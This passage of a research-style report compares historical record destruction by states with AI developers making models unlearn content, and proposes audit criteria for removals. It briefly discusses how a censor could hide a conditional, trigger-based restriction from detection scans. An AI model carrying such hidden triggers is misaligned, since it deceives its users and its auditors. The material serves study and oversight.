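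However, "protective" acts can be illegitimate. The category includes corporate cover-ups and government departments' deletion of their own files, since these protect the organisations responsible. The scholars who proposed the typology accept that one person's protection can be another's repression, but the typology includes no test for telling the two motives apart. Soviet officials could have described the seizure of the Sverdlovsk hospital records as protecting military secrets, while for the families it hid the cause of the deaths.

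It also defines repressive erasure narrowly, as the physical destruction of material. Keeping a book out of school libraries doesn't count, because the book still exists. By analogy, training a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen wouldn't count either, while removing the facts from its weights would. This definition matches the difference between suppression and removal, but it excludes most of the censorship that researchers have found in Chinese models.

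In *Memory Undone*, a short proposal for a talk, Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by mechanism instead of motive. They use "erasure" for deleting data or disabling access to it, "unlearning" for reducing the influence of data on a trained model, and "exclusion" for never collecting the data. "Forgetting" covers all of these. Any of the mechanisms can serve any of the five motives, so knowing that a developer used unlearning rather than filtering does not reveal why.

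They also raise a case in which forgetting could make a model's history more accurate. Models trained on large amounts of Russian propaganda can repeat it, and a developer might want them to unlearn it. They say it is an open question whether unlearning can do this. The idea would be easy to abuse, because a government can apply the label "propaganda" to any account it dislikes.

### How far the rules fit a model

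A hospital's record of a patient is evidence made at the time, and often the only copy. Meselson's team could only partly make up for the loss of the Sverdlovsk records. A model, by contrast, is made from copies. If a developer makes it unlearn Meselson's article, the article remains in libraries, where a historian can still look up what the model has lost.

The loss is greater for people who have no other source. A student in a country that blocks foreign websites may depend on a downloaded model for an uncensored account of an event. Someone who has never heard of the event will not think to look it up. If a few large developers all removed the same event from their models, many people could be unaware of it even though every original document survived.

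Copies protect history but make legitimate removal difficult. An agency can carry out a disposal schedule because it controls its own files. Makovska and colleagues point out that deletion in a data system has to reach every copy, cache and derived product. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, even if an approved schedule allows their destruction.

Storage cost, the usual excuse for destroying records, hardly applies to models. At two bytes per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a developer can cheaply keep the base model after unlearning. Keeping it would also satisfy the rule that destruction must stop during an investigation. Li and colleagues' suggestion of reserving the base model for approved experts is already a form of closure. The remaining objection is security, because a thief who copied the base model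 would get the hazardous knowledge along with the history.

Archivists have a partial answer to where developers could keep knowledge they remove from a public model. The *Code of Ethics* of Queen's University Archives in Canada says archivists should try to offer unwanted records to another repository before destroying them, and document what they did. A developer could likewise deposit a base model with a secure institution that has no stake in what the public version leaves out.

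Public notice needs more adaptation. A full list of the documents in a biosecurity forget set would show someone who wants to make a weapon what to read. But a disposal schedule describes types of file, not the contents of every page, and a developer could similarly announce that it was removing methods for making viruses more transmissible without naming the papers. An outside appraiser could then inspect the full list in confidence, as US appraisers already do with classified records.

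Review can also be too slow. The National Archives usually takes up to six months to review a simple schedule and can take a year or more for a complex one, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. US agencies avoid some of this delay by using general schedules that cover common types of record in advance. Developers could do the same for recurring kinds of hazardous knowledge and reserve individual review for anything that involves a documented event.

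In August 2026, the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* told agencies that models written by or for them are likely to be federal records, as are copies of agency records used for training. An agency needs an approved records schedule before it disposes of either. Ordinary commercial products such as ChatGPT are not federal records.

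An agency creates a federal record when it modifies a commercial product so significantly that the code is unique. Making a commercial model unlearn something might therefore bring it under the law, but the guidance does not settle whether changing the weights counts as changing the code, or whether unlearning counts as disposing of part of a model. The rules were written for agencies that throw a record away, but a model still exists and works after unlearning.

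### A right to be remembered

In *The Right to Be Remembered*, Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025) argue that people's contributions should remain accessible in the systems that others use to find knowledge. A search engine lists several sources, while a chatbot usually gives a single confident answer, so a person or group missing from that answer may disappear from view without anyone noticing. Zhavoronkov and his colleagues hold developers mainly responsible, because developers choose the training data and filters.

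Their main concern is neglect. They cite an analysis of 496,665 biomedical articles from 1966 to 2015, of which about 40% had a digital object identifier, a permanent code that helps people find a paper online. The share was 46–57% in countries such as the US and the UK, but at most 2% in Russia, Ukraine and Thailand. Articles without the code are harder to find, but the figures don't show that language models contain less information about them.

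They then make a much stronger claim, that the collective right to an accurate history should generally take precedence over an individual's right to erasure. They compare unlearning to a lobotomy and want developers to build the entire digital legacy of the dead into their models. This position is hard to reconcile with their statement that remembrance does not mean keeping all data, and it would give little protection to someone whose medical history had leaked. They don't discuss hazardous knowledge, although a right to a complete record would protect a weapons recipe as well as the record of a massacre.

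A developer could reply that they have no duty to make a model's knowledge complete. Archives don't keep everything, and no publisher has to cover every event. A small model can't hold all of history, and one built to write software doesn't need to. If a law required developers to include certain events, somebody would have to choose them, and a government could use that power to impose its own version of history.

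This is a good argument against a right to completeness, but it doesn't excuse deliberate concealment. An archivist who may lawfully discard most records still may not destroy one to hide a crime. A developer might have no duty to teach a model about the Sverdlovsk leak, but it would still be wrong to remove that knowledge to please the government responsible and tell users nothing had changed.

Shur-Ofry (2025), in *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory*, argues that users may deserve more from AI companies than from an ordinary publisher. People have learned to trust museums, libraries and archives with the past because preserving it is their mission. They may extend the same trust to AI companies, whose commercial interests can conflict with that mission. Shur-Ofry and Guy Pessach propose treating companies whose AI systems tell people about the past as "memory fiduciaries",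 with legal duties to their users, including a duty to aim for consistency with historical facts.

Such a duty would apply to a model that blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on tainted meat, but it would be harder to apply to one that described the city's history accurately and left out the leak. Shur-Ofry's other proposals help more with omissions. One is to tell users what data a system learned from. Another is to keep several competing models available, because asking more than one produced a wider range of historical figures in an earlier study. But competing models would help with a censored event only if at least one developer were free to include it.

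## Documented cases: how states destroyed or withdrew records

Officials who destroy records to conceal facts rarely give that as the reason. Investigators have reconstructed several cases in which a government destroyed records or took them off open shelves. These cases show which warning signs an outsider could have noticed, and whether the same signs appear when officials are restricting access to something dangerous.

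### Britain's colonial files

As British colonies approached independence, officials had to decide which papers to hand over to the new governments. The Colonial Office in London set out the general rule in a telegram of 3 May 1961, according to *Foreign and Commonwealth Office and predecessors*, The National Archives' catalogue entry for the surviving files. Officials were not to hand over papers that might embarrass the British government, other governments, police officers, soldiers, civil servants or informers, or that might compromise intelligence sources. They were also to hold back anything that ministers in the new government might use unethically.

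The programme became known as Operation Legacy. The Mail & Guardian traces its instructions to Iain Macleod, the colonial secretary. Archivists would accept some of the reasons for it, such as protecting informers who could be in real danger if a hostile minister learned their names, but not saving the government from embarrassment. Both reasons can apply to the same page, because a report of an interrogation might name an informer and describe torture.

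Hebert (2024), in *Dirty Documents and Illegible Signatures*, estimates that officials shipped about 25,000 files to Britain and burned or threw into the sea millions more. They were meant to break up the ashes, and to sink crates in deep water without currents. Hurst (2025), in *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past*, adds that many administrations let only white officials know about the sorting. In some colonies, officials took individual papers out of files and then handed over the rest. Removing individual papers is the closest of their methods to unlearning, because the new government received an archive that still worked and might look complete.

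The secret came out through a lawsuit by Kenyans whom the colonial authorities had tortured during the Emergency of 1952–60. In 2006 their lawyers asked the Foreign and Commonwealth Office for its files on the period, and it replied that it had transferred everything to the National Archives. *Breaking Open the Colonial Cupboard*, the introduction to a history of the Kenyan files, calls this a lie. But a publicly available file contained letters between the British and Kenyan governments about the removed papers, and the historian David Anderson told the court that officials had taken them before independence in December 1963. After a High Court order, the Foreign Office admitted in January 2011 that it still had files on the Emergency. They were at Hanslope Park, a high-security government compound, with thousands more from other colonies.

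Hague (2011), then foreign secretary, told Parliament that searches for the court case had made his department aware of the collection's significance. He also promised to release the files through the National Archives (Hansard, 2011). The department said it had lacked the time and staff to review them earlier. The history of the Kenyan files disputes this, because officials had spent decades keeping the collection secret and adding to it. Kenya's government had known since 1964 that files were missing and had tried to get them back. In 2013 Britain announced £19.9 million in costs and compensation for more than 5,000 Kenyans.

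The public can now consult almost all of the 19,957 files and volumes in the series, but it is much harder to find out what officials burned. *Sins of colonialists lay concealed for decades in secret archive*, a press report on the first release, explains that officials in several colonies sent London a certificate when they had destroyed files. The series includes some destruction records, but a historian writing for History Workshop complained that detailed lists were still missing. The same historian distrusted the Foreign Office's claim that Hanslope Park held no sensitive files from British Guiana, which the catalogue now lists among the territories covered.

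Hurst found no evidence of mass destruction or doctoring of records in Hong Kong, which Britain returned to China in 1997. Officials gave nearly all the original files to the next government. They also sent about 88,000 files, mostly copies, to Britain, which expected to need them. Britain has still not opened its set, and under a 1997 agreement it must consult Beijing before doing so.

### South Africa's security records

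South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated human rights violations under apartheid, had legal powers to search for missing records. *The Destruction of Records*, a chapter of its report, describes how security agencies destroyed much of their archive before the first democratic election in April 1994.

In South Africa, a 1962 law made it a crime to destroy state records without permission. In later years, the Director of Archives gave that permission. In 1978 the prime minister signed guidelines that let heads of department destroy classified records without asking the Director. The archives service didn't learn of them until 1991. That year, the public discovered that the National Intelligence Service (NIS) had destroyed the recording of a 1989 meeting between Nelson Mandela and President P.W. Botha. When the archivists objected, government lawyers advised that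 sensitive documents were by their nature not "archives", so the law didn't protect them.

The destruction then grew much larger. In March 1992 security police headquarters ordered its offices, apparently by word of mouth, to destroy all their operational records. The order covered microfilms, a computer database, papers confiscated from opponents of apartheid, and any documentation about the records. In 1993 NIS headquarters destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm within six to eight months, partly in a steelworks furnace. In June 1993 the cabinet approved guidelines that extended the practice to the whole government.

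According to the cabinet's guidelines, the aim was to protect information that mattered to the state, not to shield anyone from "mere political embarrassment". But the NIS had told its own managers to treat information as sensitive if it could embarrass the Service, the government or a public figure, or if it might show that the Service had violated people's rights and freedoms. The Commission concluded that the main purpose was to deny the new government evidence of the state's actions against its opponents, though it accepted that protecting sources was a secondary aim.

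Some of the material survived because people disobeyed or forgot. Three police offices kept lists of the files they had sent away for destruction. Investigators found eleven backup tapes of the police database and could read seven. The NIS required its staff to complete destruction certificates, but they seldom did.

The public learned about the wider programme in July 1993, when the government's Security Secretariat sent departments a circular recommending that they destroy classified papers received from elsewhere. The Director of Archives took no urgent action. A junior archivist reportedly leaked the circular to the press and then to Brian Currin, a human rights lawyer, who challenged it in court. The government agreed in September that classification alone did not exempt a record from the law, but its agencies kept destroying records. A successor to the NIS was still doing so in November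 1996, under the democratic government and in defiance of two official bans.

Offices that received the same instructions behaved differently. The Justice Ministry's directorate for security legislation had advised ministers on whom to ban, so its files could have harmed the old government. Yet it ignored the 1993 guidelines and the circular, and kept case files going back to 1949. The prison service kept the files of Mandela and other political prisoners, but it also obeyed the circular, destroying a substantial volume of classified records and completing the proper certificates for them.

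In June 1992 the Department of Foreign Affairs asked to destroy some files on special projects. When the Director of Archives replied that they should go to the archives instead, the department withdrew its request and said the files were only empty covers. Junior archivists wanted to investigate, but the Director refused.

### The Gulag registration cards

The evidence from Russia is weaker because it comes from press reports and the government disputes it. The Moscow Times' *Russia Secretly Orders Destruction of Gulag Prisoners’ Records, Media Warns* (2018) reported that a 2014 order, labelled "for internal use", required officials to destroy a Soviet labour camp prisoner's record once the prisoner turned 80. Citing the newspaper Kommersant, the article said eleven agencies had signed the order, including the Interior Ministry and the FSB, the main successor to the KGB.

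The age limit would cover almost everyone whom Stalin's government had imprisoned as an adult, even though it sounds like an ordinary rule in a disposal schedule. Anyone who had reached 80 by 2014 was born in 1934 or earlier, and was at least 18 when Stalin died in March 1953.

The order applied to registration cards, which recorded basic details about each prisoner. According to AP's *Russia's Gulag museum*, officials had often destroyed a prisoner's case file and kept only the card. For those prisoners, the card may be the last official proof that the state held them.

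Sergei Prudovsky, who researches the Gulag camps, discovered by accident that records were being destroyed. He told AFP, in *Russia orders Gulag records destroyed*, that he had asked the authorities in Magadan about one prisoner, and they answered that they had destroyed the man's record card under a 2014 order. The director of Moscow's Gulag museum then appealed to the head of the president's human rights council. A deputy interior minister denied that there was any policy of destroying records, and the ministry told Meduza that it was digitising the missing archives.

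That denial seems to contradict the reply from Magadan, unless officials there scanned the card before destroying it. If they did, historians would have lost little, and the ministry could prove the scan exists by producing it. Nobody outside the government knows how many cards are gone.

### The CIA's MKUltra files

MKUltra was a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour, in which the agency gave people LSD and other drugs, in some cases without their knowledge. The National Security Archive, a private institute that collects declassified documents, reports that the CIA's director, Richard Helms, and the programme's longtime chief, Sidney Gottlieb, destroyed most of the original records in 1973. IBTimes UK's *What Was MK-Ultra?* says that Helms gave the order when the Watergate scandal threatened to expose the agency's secrets. Gottlieb later told senators that the CIA had too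 much paper, that outsiders might misunderstand the files, and that he wanted to protect the scientists involved.

About 20,000 pages of MKUltra records survived because of a filing mistake. The branch that ran the programme normally kept its own financial papers, but in 1970 a budget office sent some of them to a records centre with the office's other old files. According to an account released by the CIA, this is why they were missed both in Gottlieb's search in 1973 and in the CIA's search for Senate investigators in 1975. The agency found them in 1977 after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. That August, senators held a hearing, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published as *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977).

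The 1975 search failed because officials looked where MKUltra files should have been, and Gottlieb had already emptied those places. The CIA has long maintained that the other records no longer exist. IBTimes UK reports that a CIA whistleblower's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2026 has called that claim into question, but an unsuccessful search can't establish whether the records still exist.

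### American records withdrawn from open shelves

Once a file is burned, nobody can check its contents against the reason given for burning it. In the US, agencies withdrew thousands of historical records from public view but kept them, so auditors could read a sample and judge whether each withdrawal was justified.

In the decade after a 1995 executive order, US agencies declassified more than a billion pages, and some mistakenly released other agencies' secrets without asking them. Congress told the Department of Energy to look for nuclear weapons data in the opened files, and several agencies searched them for their own secrets. The first of these reviews began in 1999, but the Air Force, which accounted for 70% of the withdrawals, started in 2002.

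The auditors came from the Information Security Oversight Office, a part of the National Archives that supervises government secrecy. In Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006), they counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records, not including the nuclear data. They sampled 1,353 and judged whether each met the standard for staying classified:

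| Who withdrew the records | Sample | Proper | Doubtful | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 403 of 17,702 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 427 of 3,147 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Staff of the Kennedy Library | 251 of 816 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, files that a researcher had put online | 138 of 254 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 of 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
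| Whole sample | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

The 24% at the bottom overstates the problem, because the auditors sampled the small reviews much more heavily than the Air Force's. Weighting each row by the number of records withdrawn gives about 71% proper, 17% doubtful and 12% wrong. These are rough estimates, because the auditors didn't sample three of the reviews and often had to take whichever boxes they could find.

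The auditors also marked some withdrawals wrong because the records didn't need protection, and others because reclassifying them broke the rules. Library staff had noticed some FEMA records that might help terrorists, and the agency reclassified them. The rules at the time forbade reclassifying anything that had been properly released, so the auditors marked all 134 of these withdrawals wrong, although some of the contents may have deserved protection. The FEMA records make up about two-fifths of the wrong withdrawals in the sample.

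In its review of the State Department files, the CIA deliberately withdrew harmless records so that nobody could tell which of the missing ones contained secrets. Its reviewers found that they could release 32% of the first batch in full, but the agency withheld the entire batch and about the same number of unclassified records as well. It withdrew some records just because they contained the word "intelligence".

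A developer who worried that a forget set would guide a weapon-maker might likewise pad it with harmless papers. This padding could remove history that nobody wanted to hide, as a careless keyword filter could.

The figures in the "proper" column depend on who is judging. The auditors approved 98% of their sample from the Kennedy Library. But by then other agencies had ruled on 269 of the records in the library's larger batch and found that 156 needed no classification. The auditors also criticised agencies for withdrawing records because they could, without considering whether withdrawal would do any good. Some of the information was already in print, and removing a fifty-year-old document could draw attention to it.

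The National Archives had signed secret agreements with the CIA and the Air Force about withdrawing records. Staff put a notice in the box for each record they took out, but the notices gave so little detail that readers could hardly tell whether the record was worth requesting. In December 2005 the researcher Matthew Aid wrote to the Archives about missing documents, and later sent fifteen examples. The Archivist halted reclassification until an audit was complete, according to History News Network. The agencies then agreed to tell the public how many records they withdrew. The first report, *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals*, covers April to June 2006.

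The auditors did not try to establish why agencies withdrew records, so a wrong withdrawal in their table may have resulted from caution, carelessness or concealment. They did suggest that more openness could dispel the impression that agencies were hiding embarrassments.

### Two recent American disputes

In March 2025, while the Trump administration was dismantling the US Agency for International Development (USAID), Erica Carr, a senior official at the agency, emailed staff about clearing out safes and personnel documents at its headquarters. BusinessWorld quotes her instruction to "shred as many documents first" and to save the burn bags for when the shredder was unavailable. She did not specify which documents to destroy. Unions that were suing over the dismissal of USAID's staff asked a federal court to intervene.

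Nolan (2025), in *USAID staff invited to attend a daylong event to burn and shred*, notes that officials routinely burn or shred classified material in certain situations. The National Security Archive (2025) argued that the order to burn and shred USAID documents plainly broke federal records law. Government lawyers replied, according to WOKV, that staff were clearing the space for a new tenant and that the papers were copies or derived from originals that other agencies held. The government promised to destroy no more documents at the offices for the time being. Newsday reported that one judge told the parties to work out an agreement on the records and called a restraining order an "extraordinary measure".

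If other agencies do have the originals, little or nothing is missing, and a court could ask to see them. Despite its alarming wording, the email alone doesn't show whether this was clearing out an office or destroying evidence. It became public within about a day, while there was still time to stop the disposal.

In a second dispute, the White House argued that the Presidential Records Act, which requires it to preserve official documents, was unconstitutional. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 20 May 2026 a federal judge rejected this argument, ordered the White House to obey the law, and found a "substantial risk" that it would erase records. American Oversight (2026), one of the plaintiffs, says the administration wanted to replace the law with a system that relied largely on the president's discretion. The ruling doesn't establish that anyone destroyed records.

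### Which warning signs separated the cases

In this table, the American withdrawals and the Hong Kong files are the comparison cases, where officials had largely defensible aims or preserved the records. The table omits the two recent disputes because the facts are still unclear.

| Case | Reason that could be legitimate | Secrecy | Deciding office had an interest | Paper trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
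| British colonial files | Yes, alongside embarrassment | Yes | Yes | Partly destroyed |
| South African security records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly destroyed or never made |
| Gulag cards | Yes, given afterwards | Yes | Yes | Unknown, but the cards were often the last trace |
| MKUltra | Yes, given afterwards | Yes | Yes | Mostly destroyed |
| American withdrawals | Yes | Yes | Usually | Kept, but poor |
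| Hong Kong files | Yes | Partly | Yes | Kept |

The reasons officials gave are unreliable on their own, because in every case officials could point to something that might justify their actions. These reasons became informative only when investigators could compare them with other evidence. The NIS's instructions to its managers contradicted the cabinet's assurance about embarrassment, and the American auditors could read the records the agencies had withdrawn. The British telegram is unusual in openly giving embarrassment as a reason, presumably because its writers never expected the public to see it.

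Secrecy doesn't separate the cases either. The Air Force worked under a secret agreement, but three-quarters of its withdrawals were proper. It kept the agreement secret because describing the intelligence methods it wanted to protect would have exposed them. Hiding the fact that records are missing is more suspicious than hiding what they contain. An American reader could find a notice in the box once staff had processed it, while the Foreign Office told the Kenyans' lawyers that it had nothing left to give them.

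Almost every case involved self-interest. But the audit found that agencies were more likely to withdraw a record wrongly when they thought it contained another agency's secrets than when the secrets were their own. The office with the most to hide may also be the one that best understands the danger. In South Africa, offices with plenty to hide made opposite choices. A conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone independent check a decision, but it is weak evidence that the decision was wrong.

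Whether a state also destroyed the documentation about its records distinguished the cases best. Of the four, this is also the hardest to excuse. A state may have to destroy a file because it names an informer, but a list of only file numbers and dates will rarely endanger anyone. The South African police ordered the destruction of both the records and all documentation about them, and protecting sources could explain only part of that order.

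Some colonial officials sent destruction certificates to London, and South Africa's prison service completed them even for files that it should not have destroyed. A full set of certificates therefore doesn't prove that the destruction was legitimate, and a missing certificate may only reflect poor record-keeping. The American agencies documented their decisions so poorly that the gaps delayed the audit. When documentation is missing, an investigator has to ask whether somebody removed it or never produced it.

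The comparison is also slightly circular. People call the MKUltra case a cover-up partly because so few papers remain, so it isn't surprising that cover-ups and missing papers occur together. The South African case is less circular because the Commission also had the NIS's written criteria.

Timing might be another sign, though not a reliable one. British officials acted shortly before independence, South African officials before an election, and Gottlieb as he was about to retire. All of them were about to lose control of the records. Hong Kong's officials were in the same position, but they made copies.

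For an AI model, the paper trail would include the base model, the forget set and a record of who approved the change. A developer that keeps all three allows its decisions to be audited, as the American agencies' were in 2006. If it deletes them after unlearning, an investigator may have only the finished model and the developer's explanation.

### Cases that nobody discovered

Each of these cases came to light because the concealment failed. Letters about the Kenyan files sat in a public archive, a junior archivist reportedly leaked a circular, an official in Magadan gave a frank answer, and a budget office sent its boxes to an unexpected place. Historians can't study cases where concealment succeeded completely. The South African commission asked how it could establish that a record had ever existed if officials had destroyed it along with every document that mentioned it.

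When outsiders discover erasures through surviving documents, the known cases understate how often governments destroy the paper trail completely. As a hypothetical example, suppose governments carry out 100 erasures and destroy the whole paper trail in 50 of them. If outsiders discover 60% of the erasures that left a trail but only 4% of those that didn't, they will know of 30 with a trail and two without. They would conclude that about 6% of erasures leave no paper trail, when the true figure is 50%.

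Most known cases also come from places where someone could force officials to answer questions about the records. Britain had a court willing to order a search, the US had a freedom of information law, and South Africa had a new government that wanted to find out what had happened. The KGB's seizure of the Sverdlovsk hospital records became easier to investigate only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

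Proper disposals are missing for a different reason. An archive that destroys worthless records under a published schedule gives historians little to write about. To find out how often an honest office loses its paperwork, or works in secret for good reasons, researchers would have to examine a random sample of ordinary disposals as closely as the scandals.

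## Audit criteria and safeguards, tested on worked cases

To tell whether a developer removed hazardous knowledge or erased history, an auditor needs evidence from both the model and the people who changed it. The six criteria in this table use both kinds of evidence. They are a proposal based on evidence about unlearning, censored models and state archives, not an existing standard, and nobody has tried the whole set on a real model.

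| Criterion | What the auditor measures | Access needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list of removed subjects, with reasons | Removals that the list omits or misdescribes | The public list, plus the forget set and filter rules in confidence | Entries are too vague to check |
| Matched pairs | Gaps in accuracy, refusals and slant between similar events, and between similar technical instructions | Permission to ask questions, with web search off | Too few pairs, or unequal coverage in the training data |
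| Depth test | Share of facts that return without anyone teaching them | The weights, or a developer willing to run the training | A weak method mistakes suppression for removal |
| Scan for undeclared changes | Confirmed changes that are missing from the list | The weights of the finished model and the base model | The auditor never tests the right subject, or the developer filtered it out before training |
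| Preserved original under restricted access | What the original knows and the finished model doesn't | Supervised use of the base model and any deleted documents | The original has the same gap, or someone steals it |
| Independent decision with appeal | Who asked, who decided, under what rule, and how often they refused | The records of each decision | The people deciding answer to whoever made the request |

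### Making the criteria work

A useful entry in the list gives the subject, the method, the date, the people who requested and approved the change, and the reason. It can be as general as an entry in a disposal schedule, but the reason has to be specific enough that an auditor could show it to be false. An auditor can compare "methods for making viruses more transmissible" with the documents in the forget set, but "harmful content" is too vague for that comparison. The list should also cover refusal training and outside filters, because otherwise a developer could avoid disclosure by suppressing the model's answers about an event instead of removing its knowledge of it.

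Each matched pair must contain either two events or two sets of technical instructions. An auditor might ask the model about two massacres, or ask how to culture anthrax and how to culture yeast, which is equally technical but harmless. Pairing a massacre with the anthrax procedure would show only that the model treats history and laboratory methods differently.

The auditor should first try the pairs on a model with no known reason to avoid the subject. Frank put all 64 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects and their counterparts to Gemini 3.1 Flash, which answered every one neutrally. The wording alone was therefore unlikely to explain another model's refusals. It helps to test both the downloadable weights and the company's online service. Several Qwen models that Frank reached through online services returned too many errors to score, possibly because of an extra filter.

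How many pairs an audit needs depends on the accusation. If the auditor suspects a policy covering many events, the informative pairs are those where the model answers about one event and fails on the other. If chance decided which one failed, six such pairs would all point the same way with a probability of

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 3\%$$

An auditor who suspects that a single event was removed can do better by scoring the model on that event and 39 others with similar coverage. If the event had not been removed, it would score lowest about once in 40 times, or 2.5%. This works only if the auditor chose the event beforehand, because searching through thousands of events would produce many false alarms.

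In a depth test, it is good if no hazardous knowledge returns, but if an event was wrongly withheld, it is better for the facts to return. Bogen and colleagues warn that models generalise beyond their training data, so even if nothing hazardous returns, the auditor still has to test what the model can produce.

Scans work best with a base model, which outsiders may not have. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the finished weights alone, it detected everything in some models but did little better than chance in others. A censor could also make a restriction conditional, so that the model avoids an event only when a certain phrase appears. In tests on models with secret trigger phrases, the full method flagged every triggered answer in six of nine setups, but only two-thirds in the worst one. It can't detect a trigger that never appears in the text it examines, so an auditor who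 didn't know the phrase could miss the restriction.

The developer can show that a preserved original is genuine by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it before making any changes. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and in practice nobody can create a different file with the same code. A developer that filtered the data before training should preserve the deleted documents instead.

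The people who approve a removal should include someone who knows the history as well as someone who knows the hazard, because a biologist may not notice that a filter has deleted most accounts of an accident. The approvers also need the power to refuse. If a panel has approved all of 200 requests, the auditor should read some of them to check whether the approvals were justified. People outside the company should be able to appeal and get a written answer by a deadline, because survivors and historians are more likely than the developer to notice that an event is missing.

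### What training-data laws require

Of these safeguards, current law comes closest to requiring the published list. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form and covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. A developer that fine-tuned a model to forget something should therefore arguably describe the forget set in its summary, in general terms.

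In one part of the form, developers describe how they removed material from the training data, but only material that is illegal under EU law, such as terrorist content. Virology papers and survivors' accounts of massacres are normally legal, so a developer could filter out both without mentioning either there. In another part, developers that used only some of a large public dataset describe their general approach to choosing what to use. It isn't clear whether a filter for particular subjects would count as part of that approach.

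Developers must also list the websites that supplied the most text, but only the top 10%, and small companies can list fewer. A survivors' website with a few dozen pages would be unlikely to appear even if the developer had used it. The Commission recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted site. Survivors could ask about their own website, but the developer doesn't have to answer.

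According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't publish a summary have risked fines since August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the developer used a specific work, which is the check a historian looking for one missing event would need.

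California's law on training data comes closer to requiring developers to disclose their motives. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires developers to say whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified their datasets, "including the intended purpose of those efforts". It also counts fine-tuning as training. But it requires only a high-level summary, and a developer might comply by writing that it had filtered the data for quality and safety. That would accurately describe a biosecurity filter, but a censor could also write it. The law also exempts systems made for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use.

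Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn California's AI training-transparency law. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continues (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). In November xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

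### Safety reports and outside auditors

California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a transparency report with each new model. The largest companies must include their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen says a developer can meet this duty with a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. A card showing that a biosecurity safeguard worked could apparently comply without mentioning any damage the safeguard did to the model's knowledge of history.

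*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes the thinking behind SB 53: companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to make independent audits compulsory. Annual audits of large developers start in January 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says auditors must get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the auditor and the developer can't have a financial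 interest in each other, and that the public gets a high-level summary of the audit.

The audit covers the developer's safety framework, so an auditor could use these powers to confirm that a biosecurity filter was in place without asking what else it had deleted. Developers could change this by committing in their frameworks to test each removal for damage to historical knowledge. The auditor would then have a reason to check whether they had done so.

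California's newer audit laws are weaker. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one that creates government-approved auditors and another that will require anyone who audits AI to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 the governor also asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and on placing auditors inside companies.

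Companies that sign the safety chapter of Europe's voluntary code of practice must bring in independent evaluators, with two exceptions. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can do without the evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't appoint anyone qualified. Because the comparison concerns risk, a model could be similarly safe to an earlier version and still know less history.

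Evaluators also need enough access to run the tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The European code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. An evaluator who can only chat with a model can use matched pairs but can't run a scan or a relearning test.

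### Published proposals for audits

No published standard seems to exist for auditing both whether unlearning worked technically and why it was done. Existing proposals cover parts of the problem. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest scanning models before release, and Choi and colleagues propose verified training records.

Frank offers a way to rank evidence from inside a model. The weakest evidence comes from a probe tested only on its own training examples. A probe that works on new subjects is stronger evidence, and changing the model's answers by altering its activations is stronger still. The highest level also includes studying what goes wrong when researchers alter the activations. Even evidence at that level shows only how a restriction works and doesn't explain why a developer added it.

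Marino and colleagues list six ways unlearning could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, including by reducing the risks from a model's outputs. They also warn that malicious parties could submit false deletion requests. If regulators accept unlearning as a safety measure, they will need a way to reject such requests, including those from governments.

### Three worked cases

The table gives the results that an auditor with full access could expect for three hypothetical models, each from a different developer. The first developer made its model unlearn how to produce and spread pathogens, without damaging anything else. The second made its model unlearn a massacre and called this the removal of violent extremism. The third filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and also accidentally deleted the accounts of the Sverdlovsk leak.

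| Criterion | Lost only weapon-making instructions | Lost a massacre under a safety label | Biological filter also removed the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | Specific and accurate | Says "violent extremism", but the forget set contains survivors' testimony | Specific, but doesn't mention the lost history |
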